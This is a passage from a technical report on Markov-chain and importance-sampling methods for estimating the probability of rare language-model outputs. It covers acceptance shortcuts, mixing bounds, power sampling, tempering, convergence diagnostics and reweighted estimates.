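Most model calls in a chain for rare prompts evaluate candidates that the chain then rejects. *Delayed acceptance* avoids some of these calls by first testing each candidate with an approximation that takes less compute. Let r be the usual acceptance ratio and r₁ the same ratio with the approximation in place of the target. A candidate passes the first test with probability min(1, r₁). The sampler runs the model only on candidates that pass, and accepts each with probability min(1, r/r₁).

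Bitterlich, Rudolf and Sprungk (2025), in *Delayed Acceptance Slice Sampling*, describe this two-stage rule and note that it leaves the target unchanged. The reverse move inverts both ratios. Since min(1, t) divided by min(1, 1/t) is t, the forward acceptance probability divided by the reverse one is r₁ × (r/r₁) = r, as in the ordinary test.

A poor approximation therefore slows the chain without biasing it. If r₁ is 0.1 for a candidate whose true r is 1, the chain accepts it one time in ten instead of always. Suppose a screen takes negligible time, removes 80% of candidates and lowers overall acceptance from 10% to 8%. If the accepted moves are as long as before, the chain moves 20% less per step but makes a fifth of the model calls, so it moves four times as far per call as it would without the screen. *Efficiency of delayed-acceptance random walk Metropolis algorithms* (2015) also measures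 efficiency by squared jump distance, using the acceptance rate after both tests. Because early rejections take little computation, larger proposed moves also become more worthwhile.

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues added such a screen to Wu and Hilton's gradient-guided chain. On a one-layer model, it reduced running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy, which allows about 20% more steps in the same time. Two-layer and four-layer models also ran faster. On GPT-2, both the new and the original method gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that with 65,536 model calls and probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the chain rarely visits the rare event and the effective sample sizes are tiny; 20% more steps would hardly change that.

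The modest saving may partly reflect how much this chain already uses the gradient, since a screen can help only if it contains information that the proposal lacks. The screen is described only as a lightweight gradient-based test. If it used the same estimates as Wu and Hilton's proposal and treated the gradient as unchanged by the swap, the target and proposal terms would cancel, r₁ would be 1, and every candidate would pass.

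### Several candidates per step

*Multiple-try* Metropolis draws K candidates at once, picks one with probability proportional to a weight, and accepts or rejects it with a corrected test. In general the correction needs K − 1 further draws from the chosen candidate, to represent the alternatives that the reverse move would have had. Suffix resampling can skip these draws, because once the cut is fixed, the new suffixes don't depend on the old one. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, use this simpler version with K = 5. The weight wⱼ of each candidate is its ordinary acceptance ratio, W is the sum of the weights, and the chain accepts the chosen candidate with probability

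min(1, W / (W − wⱼ + 1))

If all five weights are 0.1, the acceptance probability is 0.5/1.4, or 36%, compared with 10% for a single candidate. But five ordinary steps at 10% would have a 41% chance of moving the chain at least once. *On the fundamental limitations of multiproposal Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Pozza and Zanella, 2024) proves that K candidates can never speed up convergence by more than a factor of K, whatever the target. Multiple-try moves are therefore worthwhile only if the candidates run in parallel. For smooth, single-peaked (log-concave) targets in continuous spaces with random-walk proposals, the paper also proves that even parallel candidates gain at most on the order of (log K)². That second result does not cover text, where the gain can be closer to K as long as most candidates have almost no chance of being accepted.

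Guo and colleagues also place cuts more often where the language model is uncertain, but they leave the matching correction out of the acceptance ratio. They found that its effect was usually close to zero. But the version of their sampler that could rewrite any earlier part of the text drifted towards more probable text than the ordinary chain did. That is acceptable for their purpose, getting better answers to mathematics, programming and science questions, but a probability estimate would need the correction.

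### Writing future proposals in advance

Prefetching uses parallel hardware without changing the chain. Normally a sampler must accept or reject one proposal before it can generate the next. The possible outcomes form a tree, and the sampler can prepare proposals for several branches at once, then follow the branch that the acceptance tests select. Preparing every branch is wasteful, because over ten steps the sampler uses only ten of the 1,023 possible decisions.

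Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng (2026), in *PreSTO*, generate some successive suffix-resampling proposals in parallel. Suppose the first proposal keeps 12 tokens and the second keeps 8. The second rewrite starts from the same 8 tokens whether or not the chain accepts the first, so the language model can write both at once. If the second proposal keeps 15 tokens, its starting text depends on the first decision, and the version needed if the chain accepts can't be started until the first rewrite has produced tokens 13 to 15. Jiang and colleagues prove that the parallel chain has the same transition probabilities as the sequential one.

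The method sped up three samplers for model answers in tests with five language models and seven sets of questions. The median speedup was 1.71 times for Karan and Du's suffix-resampling chain, 1.91 times for a variant that chooses cuts by the model's uncertainty, and 2.33 times for a multiple-try chain. Part of the multiple-try speedup comes from more efficient code. For the first two samplers, the median run made 3.9 times fewer model calls, but each call took 2.1 times as long. On one set of programming problems, each batch of up to 20 rewrites completed about five steps, and the method ran 1.44 times as fast as the sequential chain. Predicting which branches the chain would reach made it another 1.37 times as fast.

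These savings are in waiting time, not computation, because the model wrote about four rewrites for every step the chain completed. Separate chains would use the same hardware without discarding any rewrites, but each would need its own burn-in. Prefetching wastes fewer rewrites when the chain rejects almost all of them, as it may for rare prompts. A rejection leaves the prompt unchanged, so the sampler can write 20 rewrites of the current prompt and test them in order until it accepts one. At an acceptance rate of one in 1,300, a batch completes nearly 20 steps on average.

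## How long the chain takes to mix

Faster steps help only if the chain can reach every important kind of triggering prompt in a feasible number of steps. The limit is usually a bottleneck, where the chain seldom moves from one set of prompts to another.

### Conductance

*Conductance* measures the worst bottleneck. Take a set A of texts that holds at most half of the target's probability. Its escape rate is the chance that a chain leaves A in one step, if the chain is in A and distributed there according to the target:

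Φ(A) = Σ π(x) K(outside A | x) / π(A)

The sum runs over the texts x in A, and K is again the probability of a full step, including the acceptance test. The conductance Φ is the smallest escape rate among all such sets. *Fast-Mixing Markov Chains without Gradients* (2026) gives the equivalent definition for continuous spaces.

Low conductance forces slow mixing. A lemma in *Mixing Time of Conditional Two Star Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) implies that a chain started in A in this way leaves within t steps with probability at most tΦ(A). After t steps it is therefore still in A with probability at least 1 − tΦ(A), while the target puts at most 1/2 there. The total variation distance is at least 1/2 − tΦ(A), so it cannot fall to 1/4 before

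t = 1/(4Φ)

For example, with uniform swaps on the matching pair, the chain has a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of leaving "cat cat" at each step, so it takes at least 5,500 steps to mix.

High conductance guarantees fast mixing, but much less tightly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses a bound of this kind for a chain over language-model text. For a chain that satisfies detailed balance and stays put at least half the time, the standard form is

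t ≤ (2/Φ²) × ln(4/π_min)

where π_min is the smallest target probability of any text. If Φ is 0.01 and the target is uniform over 10⁹⁸ prompts, the mixing time lies somewhere between 25 steps and 4.5 million. A good start narrows the range. If no text is more than β times as likely at the start as under the target, β replaces 1/π_min, and β = 10 lowers the upper bound to 74,000 steps.

### Separate groups of triggering prompts

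Suppose a model repeats itself endlessly when given either a request for a long Spanish word list or a fragment of broken code. Changing one into the other token by token produces prompts that are half word list request and half code, which don't cause the repetition. The level set target assigns these intermediate prompts probability zero, so the conductance is zero and the chain never moves from one kind of prompt to the other.

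With the tilted distribution the chain can cross, but only as often as it visits the prompts in between. Let A be one group, and let its boundary be all the texts outside A that one edit can reach from it. By detailed balance, the flow out of A equals the flow into A, which can come only from the boundary. So

Φ(A) ≤ π(boundary)/π(A)

If A holds half the target's probability and its boundary holds one millionth, the mixing time is at least 125,000 steps. This bound holds for any way of choosing the edit. Gradients can help a single-token chain find the best crossing out of A, but they cannot make the boundary more probable under the target.

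Lowering the temperature can slow mixing sharply. Sana and colleagues prove this for masked-model chains in which a temperature τ divides the model's token scores. They consider a set of texts where any replacement token that would take the chain out of the set scores at least Δ lower than the token it replaces. The chance of leaving the set in one step is then at most |V| exp(−Δ/τ), where |V| is the vocabulary size. If the set also holds at most half the long-run probability, the mixing time is at least exp(Δ/τ)/(4|V|). With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and Δ = 20, this lower bound is about 2,500 steps at τ = 1 and more than a trillion at τ = 0.5.

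The researchers prove that at high temperatures, where tokens barely influence each other, mixing takes on the order of n log n steps for n tokens. For BERT, the proof applies only when the temperature τ is above 10, which is far too high for coherent text, but in experiments the chains mixed quickly well below that. The researchers started pairs of RoBERTa chains from different passages and made their random choices agree as often as possible. The pairs began to merge within 10,000 steps at a τ of about 1.5 to 2, with longer texts needing higher values. Mixing is slow at the model's normal setting, τ = 1, which is below this range.

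Chains often get stuck in repetitive text. Sana and colleagues took 200 texts, each with 90 exclamation marks among its 100 tokens, and computed the expected effect of one BERT step. The expected number of exclamation marks rose in every case, even at τ = 1. Dorman and colleagues had a similar problem when searching for hard-to-read completions from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They scored completions with a readability index that rises with word and sentence length. Some of the highest-scoring completions repeated "ru" dozens of times, and the model still gave them high probability. Dorman and colleagues capped the score at 15, because people normally read the index as a whole number from 1 to 14. They found that the cap also helped the chain, since very rare completions with both extreme scores and high probability had led to very low acceptance rates.

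### Why suffix resampling freezes the opening

Suffix resampling can jump between groups by rewriting the whole prompt, but on the level set target such a rewrite is accepted only as often as a plain sample reaches the level. If one plain sample in a million does, the chain mostly accepts cuts near the end of the prompt, which keep nearly everything that made the score high.

For example, suppose p draws 20 tokens independently, each with probability 1/2 of being "suitable", and the level set contains the prompts whose tokens are all suitable. The level set then has probability 2⁻²⁰, just under one in a million. Rewriting the last j tokens of a prompt in the set keeps it there with probability 2⁻ʲ, which halves with each additional token rewritten.

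| Tokens rewritten | Chance of acceptance | Average steps between accepted rewrites of at least this length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 320 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 15 | 0.003% | 330,000 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 21 million |

The overall acceptance rate of 5% overstates how well the chain mixes, because 97% of accepted rewrites change at most the last five tokens. The first token changes once in 21 million steps. In the same number of draws, plain sampling would find about 20 triggering prompts, each with its own opening. The conductance bound gives a mixing time of at least five million steps.

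The tilted distribution makes the problem less severe. In the earlier bell-curve example, the chain accepted one in 1,300 complete rewrites when the target was centred on a one-in-a-million score. Only one cut in 20 falls before the first token, so the opening token would change about once every 26,000 steps.

### Power sampling

The most detailed work on frozen openings concerns long answers to mathematics and programming questions. Karan and Du sample answers from the *power distribution*, which is proportional to p(x)^α for some α above 1. They argue that answers with high overall probability under a model are more often correct, so sharpening p should improve reasoning without further training. In this report's terms, the power distribution is a tilted distribution with log p(x) as the score and T = 1/(α − 1), so their usual α of 4 corresponds to T = 1/3.

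Their sampler grows the text in blocks to avoid starting from a bad complete answer:

1. Extend the current text by 192 tokens, sampling at temperature 1/α.
2. Run ten steps of suffix resampling on the whole text so far, with uniformly random cuts.
3. Repeat until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Early tokens get most of their chances to change while the text is short. In a full-length run, on average only about 1.8 of the 160 cuts fall within the first ten tokens, and 0.5 of these come during the first block. The chain rejects some of the resulting rewrites.

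On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.6% with ordinary sampling to 74.8% with the Markov chain. Sampling each token at low temperature gave 69.0%, and reinforcement learning on similar problems gave 78.5%. Accuracy increased up to ten steps per block, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and then levelled off.

Growing a prompt in blocks would require scoring its unfinished versions. This is usually possible, since the beginning of a prompt is itself a prompt, but the score may be a poor predictor of the finished prompt's score.

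Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, also found an error in the published implementation. Each rewrite stops at the current text's length, so an answer can become shorter but never longer again. The exact test would reject all shortenings because the reverse move is impossible, but the code can accept them. Letting every rewrite run to the same maximum length corrects this. In a two-token example, the faulty chain's total variation distance from the target settles at 1/2, while the corrected chain's falls below 0.01 after ten steps.

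### Cutting where the model makes a decision

A long answer contains a few consequential choices, such as whether to prove a result by induction or by contradiction, and many tokens that merely carry them out. If the choice comes at token 10 of 1,000, a uniform cut reconsiders it about 1% of the time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, therefore cut more often where the model's uncertainty jumps. Let hₜ be the entropy of the model's prediction for token t, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens. The jump and the chance of cutting at position m are

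Δₜ = max(0, hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

λ(m|x) ∝ Δₘ^β

With their setting of β = 4, a jump twice as large gets 16 times the weight. They use the jump in entropy rather than the entropy itself because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. The entropies come from model runs the sampler needs anyway. Since the cut probabilities depend on the text, the acceptance ratio must include the factor λ(m|x')/λ(m|x). Positions with no jump never get a cut, so every position needs a small minimum probability to guarantee irreducibility.

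To test the rule, they cut answers at positions where the entropy jump was in the top or bottom tenth, then rewrote the rest 16 times from each position. On average, 63% of the final answers were distinct after cuts at large jumps, compared with 47% after cuts at small ones. Large jumps identify decisions, though many cuts elsewhere also change the answer.

Their theorem concerns a tree of possible answers. At each position the next token is either determined or a choice, and every complete answer contains k choices. With entropy-based cuts, the mixing time to a fixed accuracy is at most on the order of k. With uniform cuts, it is at least on the order of N/b, where N is the number of tokens and b is the position of the first choice. For a 3,000-token answer with ten choices, the first at token 5, k is 10 and N/b is 600, but both bounds also include unknown constant factors.

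The proof makes strong assumptions:

- All possible answers have nearly equal probability under the target.
- The proposal gives no continuation much less than its equal share.
- Every choice produces the same entropy jump, and no other token produces any.
- The branches after each choice have identical structure.
- The chain runs on complete texts, without growing them in blocks.

The first two assumptions ensure that the chain accepts a rewrite from an early choice reasonably often, but this doesn't hold for rare prompts. In the 20-token example, a complete rewrite would succeed only once in a million attempts, even if every cut fell before the first token. Better cuts can increase the number of such attempts by at most a factor of 20.

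The rule did improve the accuracy of answers. The figures below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. HumanEval contains programming problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME26 contains competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Chain, uniform cuts | Chain, entropy-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 35.9 | 62.3 | 67.4 | 71.9 |
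| HumanEval | 33.0 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.4 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
| AIME26 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 9.4 |

Choosing cut points by entropy gave higher accuracy than choosing them uniformly for all five models on all four benchmarks, by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as support for faster mixing, but accuracy does not measure how far the chain is from its target distribution.

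### Sampling or search?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that power samplers do not converge at realistic budgets. They conclude that these methods work as searches for probable text and are largely insensitive to α.

They ran Karan and Du's chain for 400 steps and compared its decisions with those of a greedy version that ignores the proposal correction. As α increased, the decisions became similar, and the chain stayed at the same texts for longer. Rewriting a block can change its log-probability by tens of units. Ignoring the proposal correction, a candidate whose log-probability is 20 lower is accepted with probability of about 10⁻¹³ at α = 1.5 and 10⁻³⁵ at α = 4. Both are effectively zero, so the choice of α makes no practical difference here. Long stays alone do not prove failure, because a correct chain also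 stays in place for long periods when a few texts hold most of the target's probability.

The evidence is stronger for Power-SMC, a sampler that grows many texts in parallel and periodically copies those with the largest weights. With 64 texts and α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. On one MATH500 question, the samples had nearly the same log-probabilities whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4.

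Selecting texts by their probability reproduced much of Power-SMC's benefit. Talwar and colleagues drew 16 low-temperature answers and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. On GPQA, this was 0.3 to 0.7 points more accurate than Power-SMC for all three models. On MATH500, it matched Power-SMC for one model and was about three points worse for the other two. A version that kept and copied the four most probable texts every 64 tokens came within one point of Power-SMC on MATH500 for every model.

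In these accuracy comparisons, Zhou and colleagues tested their own chain, not Karan and Du's, against a similar selection method that generated about the same number of tokens. Their chain scored higher in all six tests against ordinary samples and in five of six against low-temperature samples. It may therefore search better than selection does, but this result does not show that it samples correctly.

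In the last test, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution directly, which avoids the mixing problem. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best accuracy of any method on both benchmarks. For Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6%. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed towards very short answers, because each extra token usually lowers a text's total probability, and raising that probability to the fourth power makes short answers far more dominant. The approximate samplers avoided this failure because they had not converged.

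A sampler can therefore give better answers because it does not sample from its target distribution, and the same can happen with rare prompts. Suppose 90% of triggering prompts are word lists and 10% are broken code. A method that returns only broken code triggers the behaviour every time, but it misrepresents how the behaviour would usually arise.

### Annealing and parallel tempering

*Annealing* starts the chain at a high temperature, where it moves easily, and lowers the temperature in stages. Dorman and colleagues used ten stages of 40,000 steps for each tail of the score distribution. They started each stage from the last text of the previous one, so that it began close to its target.

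Annealing does not ensure that groups appear in the right proportions. Suppose group A has one tenth of group B's probability under p, but its prompts score 12 and B's score 8. At T = 4, A should hold 21% of the two groups' combined probability, and at T = 1 it should hold 85%. If the chain stops crossing between them below T = 4, about 21% of annealed chains end in A instead of 85%, and running more chains does not correct the error.

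*Parallel tempering* keeps the high-temperature chains running and lets neighbouring chains exchange texts. Suppose the chain at temperature T₁ is at x and a colder chain at T₂ is at y. They swap with probability

min(1, exp((1/T₂ − 1/T₁) × (s(x) − s(y))))

The factors of p cancel and both scores are already stored, so a swap requires no model call. When a swap is proposed, a higher-scoring text always moves to the colder chain. With T₁ = 2 and T₂ = 1, a text that scores one point lower than the colder chain's text moves there 61% of the time, and one that scores eight points lower moves there 1.8% of the time. The temperatures must therefore be close enough for the chains' scores to overlap. Unlike annealing, swapping keeps correcting the proportions at every temperature, and the joint process leaves all the target distributions unchanged.

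Theodoropoulos and colleagues applied swaps between chains to power sampling, with a different α for each chain. On Qwen3-8B, their method reached 88.0% on MATH500. One long chain that generated as many tokens reached 85.6%, and the same number of separate chains without swaps reached 86.0%. On two years of AIME problems, the swaps added 1.6 points, which is one question out of 60. Swapping took about 0.1% of the running time, but four chains needed 3.7 times as much memory for stored model results.

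*Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) proves that a related method, in which a single chain moves between temperatures, can mix in polynomial time when the target is a mixture in continuous space, but no such guarantee exists for prompts. At the highest temperature the chain samples from a distribution close to p, so it finds a one-in-a-million group about as rarely as plain sampling does. Tempering can help if the score rises gradually on the way to that group, because the intermediate chains then collect prompts that partly succeed, but it can't help if only a complete trigger raises the score.

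### Mixing moves and starting points

Combining small edits with suffix resampling removes some bottlenecks with little downside. If the chain chooses between the two kinds of move with equal probability, its escape rate from any set is the average of the two moves' escape rates. A set can therefore trap the combined chain only if it traps the chains that use each move alone. In the 20-token example, a frequency-weighted swap picks the first position one time in 20 and finds a suitable token half the time. Using swaps for half the steps changes the first token about once every 80 steps instead of once every 21 million.

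When p is a language model, swaps near the beginning are accepted less often because they make the words that follow less likely. But even at the 2% acceptance rate that Nando Tezoh and colleagues observed, a swap-only chain would change each of 20 tokens about once in 1,000 steps. Swaps cannot turn a word list into broken code, so the combined chain may also need tempering.

Starting many chains from different prompts can reveal several groups, but the share of chains in each group then depends on how the researcher chose the starting prompts. If each group's escape rate is one in a million, then by the lemma above, a chain started from the target distribution restricted to one group has at most a 1% chance of leaving that group within 10,000 steps.

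Dorman and colleagues recommended longer chains over more chains because doubling the number of steps changed some estimates in the far tails by nearly their whole value. Running more chains reduces only random error, while running longer ones also reduces the bias from the starting point.

### Convergence diagnostics

The effective sample size of a run of n steps is

n / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ...))

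where ρⱼ is the correlation between values of a chosen statistic j steps apart. If the correlation starts at 0.99 and shrinks by 1% with each further step, 10,000 steps are worth about 50 independent draws.

The Gelman-Rubin statistic compares several chains. Let W be the average variance of the chosen statistic within each chain, and V the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains it is approximately

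R = √(1 + V/W)

If all the chains have converged, V is small and R is close to 1. For example, if four chains have W = 1, and two average 0 while the other two average 2, then V is 4/3 and R is 1.53, a clear warning that they have not converged. Dorman and colleagues discarded every stage at which R reached 1.1. This cutoff is fairly loose, because the standard deviation of the chains' averages can still be about 46% of the spread within a chain.

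Both diagnostics apply only to the statistic the researcher chooses. In the example with frozen openings, every prompt in the level set has the same score, and late tokens change quickly, so neither diagnostic would reveal that the first word has never changed. Computing R separately for features such as opening words, language, topic and length is therefore worthwhile.

### When every chain misses the same group

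Comparing chains cannot reveal a group that none of them has visited. Suppose one group contains 1% of the triggering probability and is easy to find, while another contains 99% but each chain finds it 5% of the time. Ten independent chains all miss the larger group 60% of the time. When they do, the chains agree with each other, so R is close to 1, and the effective sample size can be large, but an estimate based on the visited group is 100 times too low.

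*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) demonstrates this kind of failure with an engineering problem. The input is two independent standard normal variables, and the event occurs if the first reaches 4 or the second reaches 5. The first condition has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000 and the second about 2.9 in ten million. But the score rises much earlier along the second variable, so a value of 2 on the second scores higher than a value of 3.5 on the first. A sampler that follows rising scores can therefore end up entirely in the less probable region and give an estimate about 110 times too low.

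A standard sampler moves Markov chains through a series of targets that approach the rare event. In 100 runs on this problem, its estimates formed two peaks, one from runs that reached the main region and one from runs that missed it. The average over all runs could still be acceptable, but a researcher who ran the sampler once would not know which kind of run it was.

A remedy called niching deliberately searches for new regions. After each short chain, the algorithm records the best point it found and excludes the surrounding region from later searches. It treats two points as belonging to different regions if the score halfway between them is lower than the score at either point. Ordinary chains then start from the recorded points, and importance weights correct the final estimate. Two prompts have no natural halfway point, so this test does not transfer directly to text.

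For prompts, researchers can check mixing by collecting triggers by other means, such as user reports or a gradient-guided search, and comparing them with the chain's samples. If a known trigger has substantial probability under the target but no chain started elsewhere reaches anything like it, the chains have not mixed. Starting a chain from that trigger can then show whether that group of similar triggers is also hard to leave. Researchers can also lower L until plain sampling finds a few hundred hits, then compare these with the chain's samples at the same level. If the two sets differ, the chain has a problem that will probably get worse at higher levels. Even if they agree, the chain may fail to mix at those higher levels.

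## Estimating a rare probability by reweighting a chain's samples

A chain that has mixed on the tilted distribution q produces triggering prompts far more often than p does. Estimating the behaviour's probability under p requires correcting for that excess, which importance sampling does by weighting each sample.

### The weights and the normalising constant

For the tilted distribution, p(x) cancels from the weight:

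w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = Z exp(−s(x)/T)

The behaviour's probability P is the average of w(x) over samples x from q, with w(x) replaced by 0 when x doesn't trigger the behaviour. The chain has already stored every score, so only Z is still unknown.

Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same samples. The average of p(x)/q(x) under q is the sum of p(x) over all texts, which is 1. Therefore

Z = 1 / E_q[exp(−s(x)/T)]

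where E_q is the average under q. Replacing both averages with sums over the chain's samples gives

P̂ = Σ exp(−s(x)/T) over triggering samples / Σ exp(−s(x)/T) over all samples

In the earlier example of two matching words, matches have probability 0.1% under p, and s/T is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Out of 100,000 samples from q, about 95,660 are matches and 4,340 are mismatches. Each match has weight exp(−10), or 0.000045, and each mismatch has weight 1, so the matches have a total weight of 4.34 and the mismatches 4,340. The estimated probability of a match is 4.34/(4,340 + 4.34), which is 0.1%.

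Triggering prompts with low scores carry the most weight. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the target token's logit can take many different values and still be the highest. At T = 1, a triggering prompt whose target logit is 3 lower than another's counts 20 times as much. A few low-scoring prompts can therefore determine most of the estimate, and the chain visits these least often relative to their probability under p.

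### Consistent but not exactly unbiased

If Z were known and the samples came exactly from q, the weighted average would be *unbiased*, meaning that its mean over repeated runs would equal P. The estimate P̂ is generally biased because it is a ratio of two random sums, and the mean of such a ratio usually differs from the ratio of the sums' means. It is still *consistent*, meaning that it converges to P as the run gets longer.

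The difference is large in short runs. In the matching-word example, 20 independent samples from q have a 41% chance of all being matches. The two sums are then equal and the estimate is 100%, so the mean over many runs is more than 400 times the true value. With 1,000 samples, the bias is about 2% of P, while the random error is about 16%. The bias shrinks as 1/n and the random error as 1/√n, so the bias from the ratio hardly matters in long runs. A chain has a second bias because its first samples depend on where it started, and burn-in reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

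An unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate in most runs. The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues extends many unfinished completions in parallel, copies some and drops others, and adjusts their weights so that the final estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. In one test, the method estimated the probability of a toxic story, which was about 1.24 in 100,000. When it grouped the unfinished completions at random, about nine runs in ten returned zero, and a few very high estimates made up for them in the average.

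### What happens when the chain misses something

Suppose the chain explores only a set S of prompts but samples correctly within it. In the formula for P̂, the factors exp(s/T) from the sampling and exp(−s/T) from the weights cancel, and the estimate converges to

p(triggering prompts in S) / p(S)

This is the probability of the behaviour given that the prompt lies in S. If S contains nearly all ordinary prompts but only half of the triggering probability, the estimate is half the true value. If S contains no triggers, the estimate is zero. The weights don't reveal the omission, because the missing triggers have so little probability under p that p(S) is still almost 1. Such an omission would fit the GPT-2 results of Cao and colleagues, whose estimates were too low, probably because their chain rarely reached the rare event.

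A chain can also miss the ordinary prompts when the tilt is too strong, which makes p(S) small and the estimate too high. Suppose again that the scores under p follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the event is a one-in-a-million score. The table gives the typical error, as a percentage of P, for 65,536 independent samples from q.

| Temperature T | Share of samples that trigger the behaviour | Typical error |
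|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.0001% | 390% |
| σ | 0.009% | 43% |
| σ/2 | 0.3% | 8% |
| σ/3 | 4% | 35% |

The best temperature for estimating the trigger probability from a single chain is close to σ/2, where only about three samples in a thousand are triggers. The chain finds the most triggers at σ/4.75, where they make up half its samples, but almost none of its samples have ordinary scores, so the sum that estimates 1/Z leaves out most of p. The probability estimate is then typically about three times too high, or roughly a hundred times too high if the samples are so correlated that they are equivalent to only 100 independent ones.

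### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton's comparison on transformers with one, two and four layers is the most direct test of a Markov chain over prompts. They used eight prompt distributions with independent tokens, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, capital letters, English words and Spanish tokens. Some distributions fix part of the prompt, such as a colon at the end.

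For each model and distribution, the targets are 256 tokens chosen at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in the reference runs of 2³² prompts. Each target has its own score and so needs its own chain.

For each target, the experiment ran 32 parallel walks of 3,072 steps each, using the single-token gradient proposal described earlier. Discarding the first third of each walk as burn-in leaves 65,536 of the 98,304 samples. This matches the nominal budget of 2¹⁶ model calls only if burn-in and backward passes don't count.

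The main competitor was independent-token gradient sampling, which also tilts p towards a high logit but draws every token independently. It multiplies each token's frequency under p by exp(average gradient/T), where the average runs over earlier samples, and updates this distribution as it goes. The distribution is a product of per-token distributions that each sum to 1, so its weights can be computed exactly without estimating Z. The method also needs no burn-in, but it cannot represent a requirement that tokens match.

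### Itakura-Saito loss

Ordinary squared error is useless for comparing estimates of probabilities this small, because an estimate of zero would always look accurate. Wu and Hilton instead use the *Itakura-Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

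| Error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| Factor of 100 | 3.62 | 94.4 |

This asymmetry suits safety work, where missing a risk is usually worse than exaggerating it. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of P minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of P. Deliberately raising every estimate therefore does not reduce the expected loss.

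An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and a chain that finds no triggers returns exactly that. Wu and Hilton therefore pass every estimate through a fitted correction before scoring it:

corrected estimate = a P̂ᶜ + b

The constants a and c shift and stretch the estimates on a logarithmic scale, and b sets a floor. Wu and Hilton choose all three to minimise the loss, separately for each method and prompt distribution. To avoid rewarding overfitting, they score each target token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

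The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Independent-token gradient sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The constant guess gives the same answer for every target token. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant would have a loss of 2.39, close to the measured losses. The chain's loss is 36% to 44% lower than the constant's, so its samples contain information about which tokens are rarer.

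Even with the correction, the chain's estimates are often only close to the right order of magnitude. A method would have a loss of 1.5 if its estimates were always about 11 times too high, or always about 4 times too low.

Independent-token sampling does better than the chain on the one-layer model and clearly worse on the four-layer model, while the chain's loss hardly changes. This fits the earlier explanation that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions, but three small models are weak evidence about how either method would do on a large one. Both importance sampling methods also outperformed activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's logits and extends it into the tail without searching for triggers.

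Accuracy varies considerably between prompt distributions, which the averages do not show. A method's estimates can track the true probabilities well on one distribution and scatter widely on another, so the difference of 0.05 between the two samplers on the two-layer model is too small to rank them. A researcher with a new prompt distribution cannot assume that the average loss applies to it.

The fitted correction also makes the results look better than a user could expect in practice, because fitting it requires targets with known probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown probability could fit the correction only on more common events and would have to hope that it still applied to rarer ones.

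### Tuning the temperature on less rare events

Choosing the temperature has the same difficulty. Wu and Hilton tried nine values from 0.2 to 5, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each model and distribution, they kept the value with the lowest loss on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. These tokens are more common than those in the main test, so plain sampling can measure their probabilities fairly easily, and the tuning did not use the test's answers.

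Rarer events need a stronger tilt. In the bell-curve example, the best temperature is about σ/1.8 for an event of probability 10⁻⁴, σ/2.25 for 10⁻⁶ and σ/2.7 for 10⁻⁹. With 65,536 independent samples, using the temperature tuned for 10⁻⁴ to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ would give a typical error of about 110%, compared with 25% at the best temperature. This mismatch may explain part of the chain's loss on the rarest tokens.

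### Pooling several tilts with MBAR

A single tilted chain has to cover both ordinary prompts, which determine Z, and triggers, which determine the numerator. When chains are run at several temperatures, the mildest tilts cover ordinary prompts, the strongest cover triggers, and those in between connect the two.

The *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio*, or MBAR, combines all these samples into one estimate. Michael Shirts and John Chodera published it in 2008 for problems in physical chemistry. Suppose there are Nₖ samples from the tilted distribution with temperature Tₖ and normalising constant Zₖ. For each sample x in the pool, whichever chain it came from, let

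D(x) = Σₖ Nₖ exp(s(x)/Tₖ)/Zₖ

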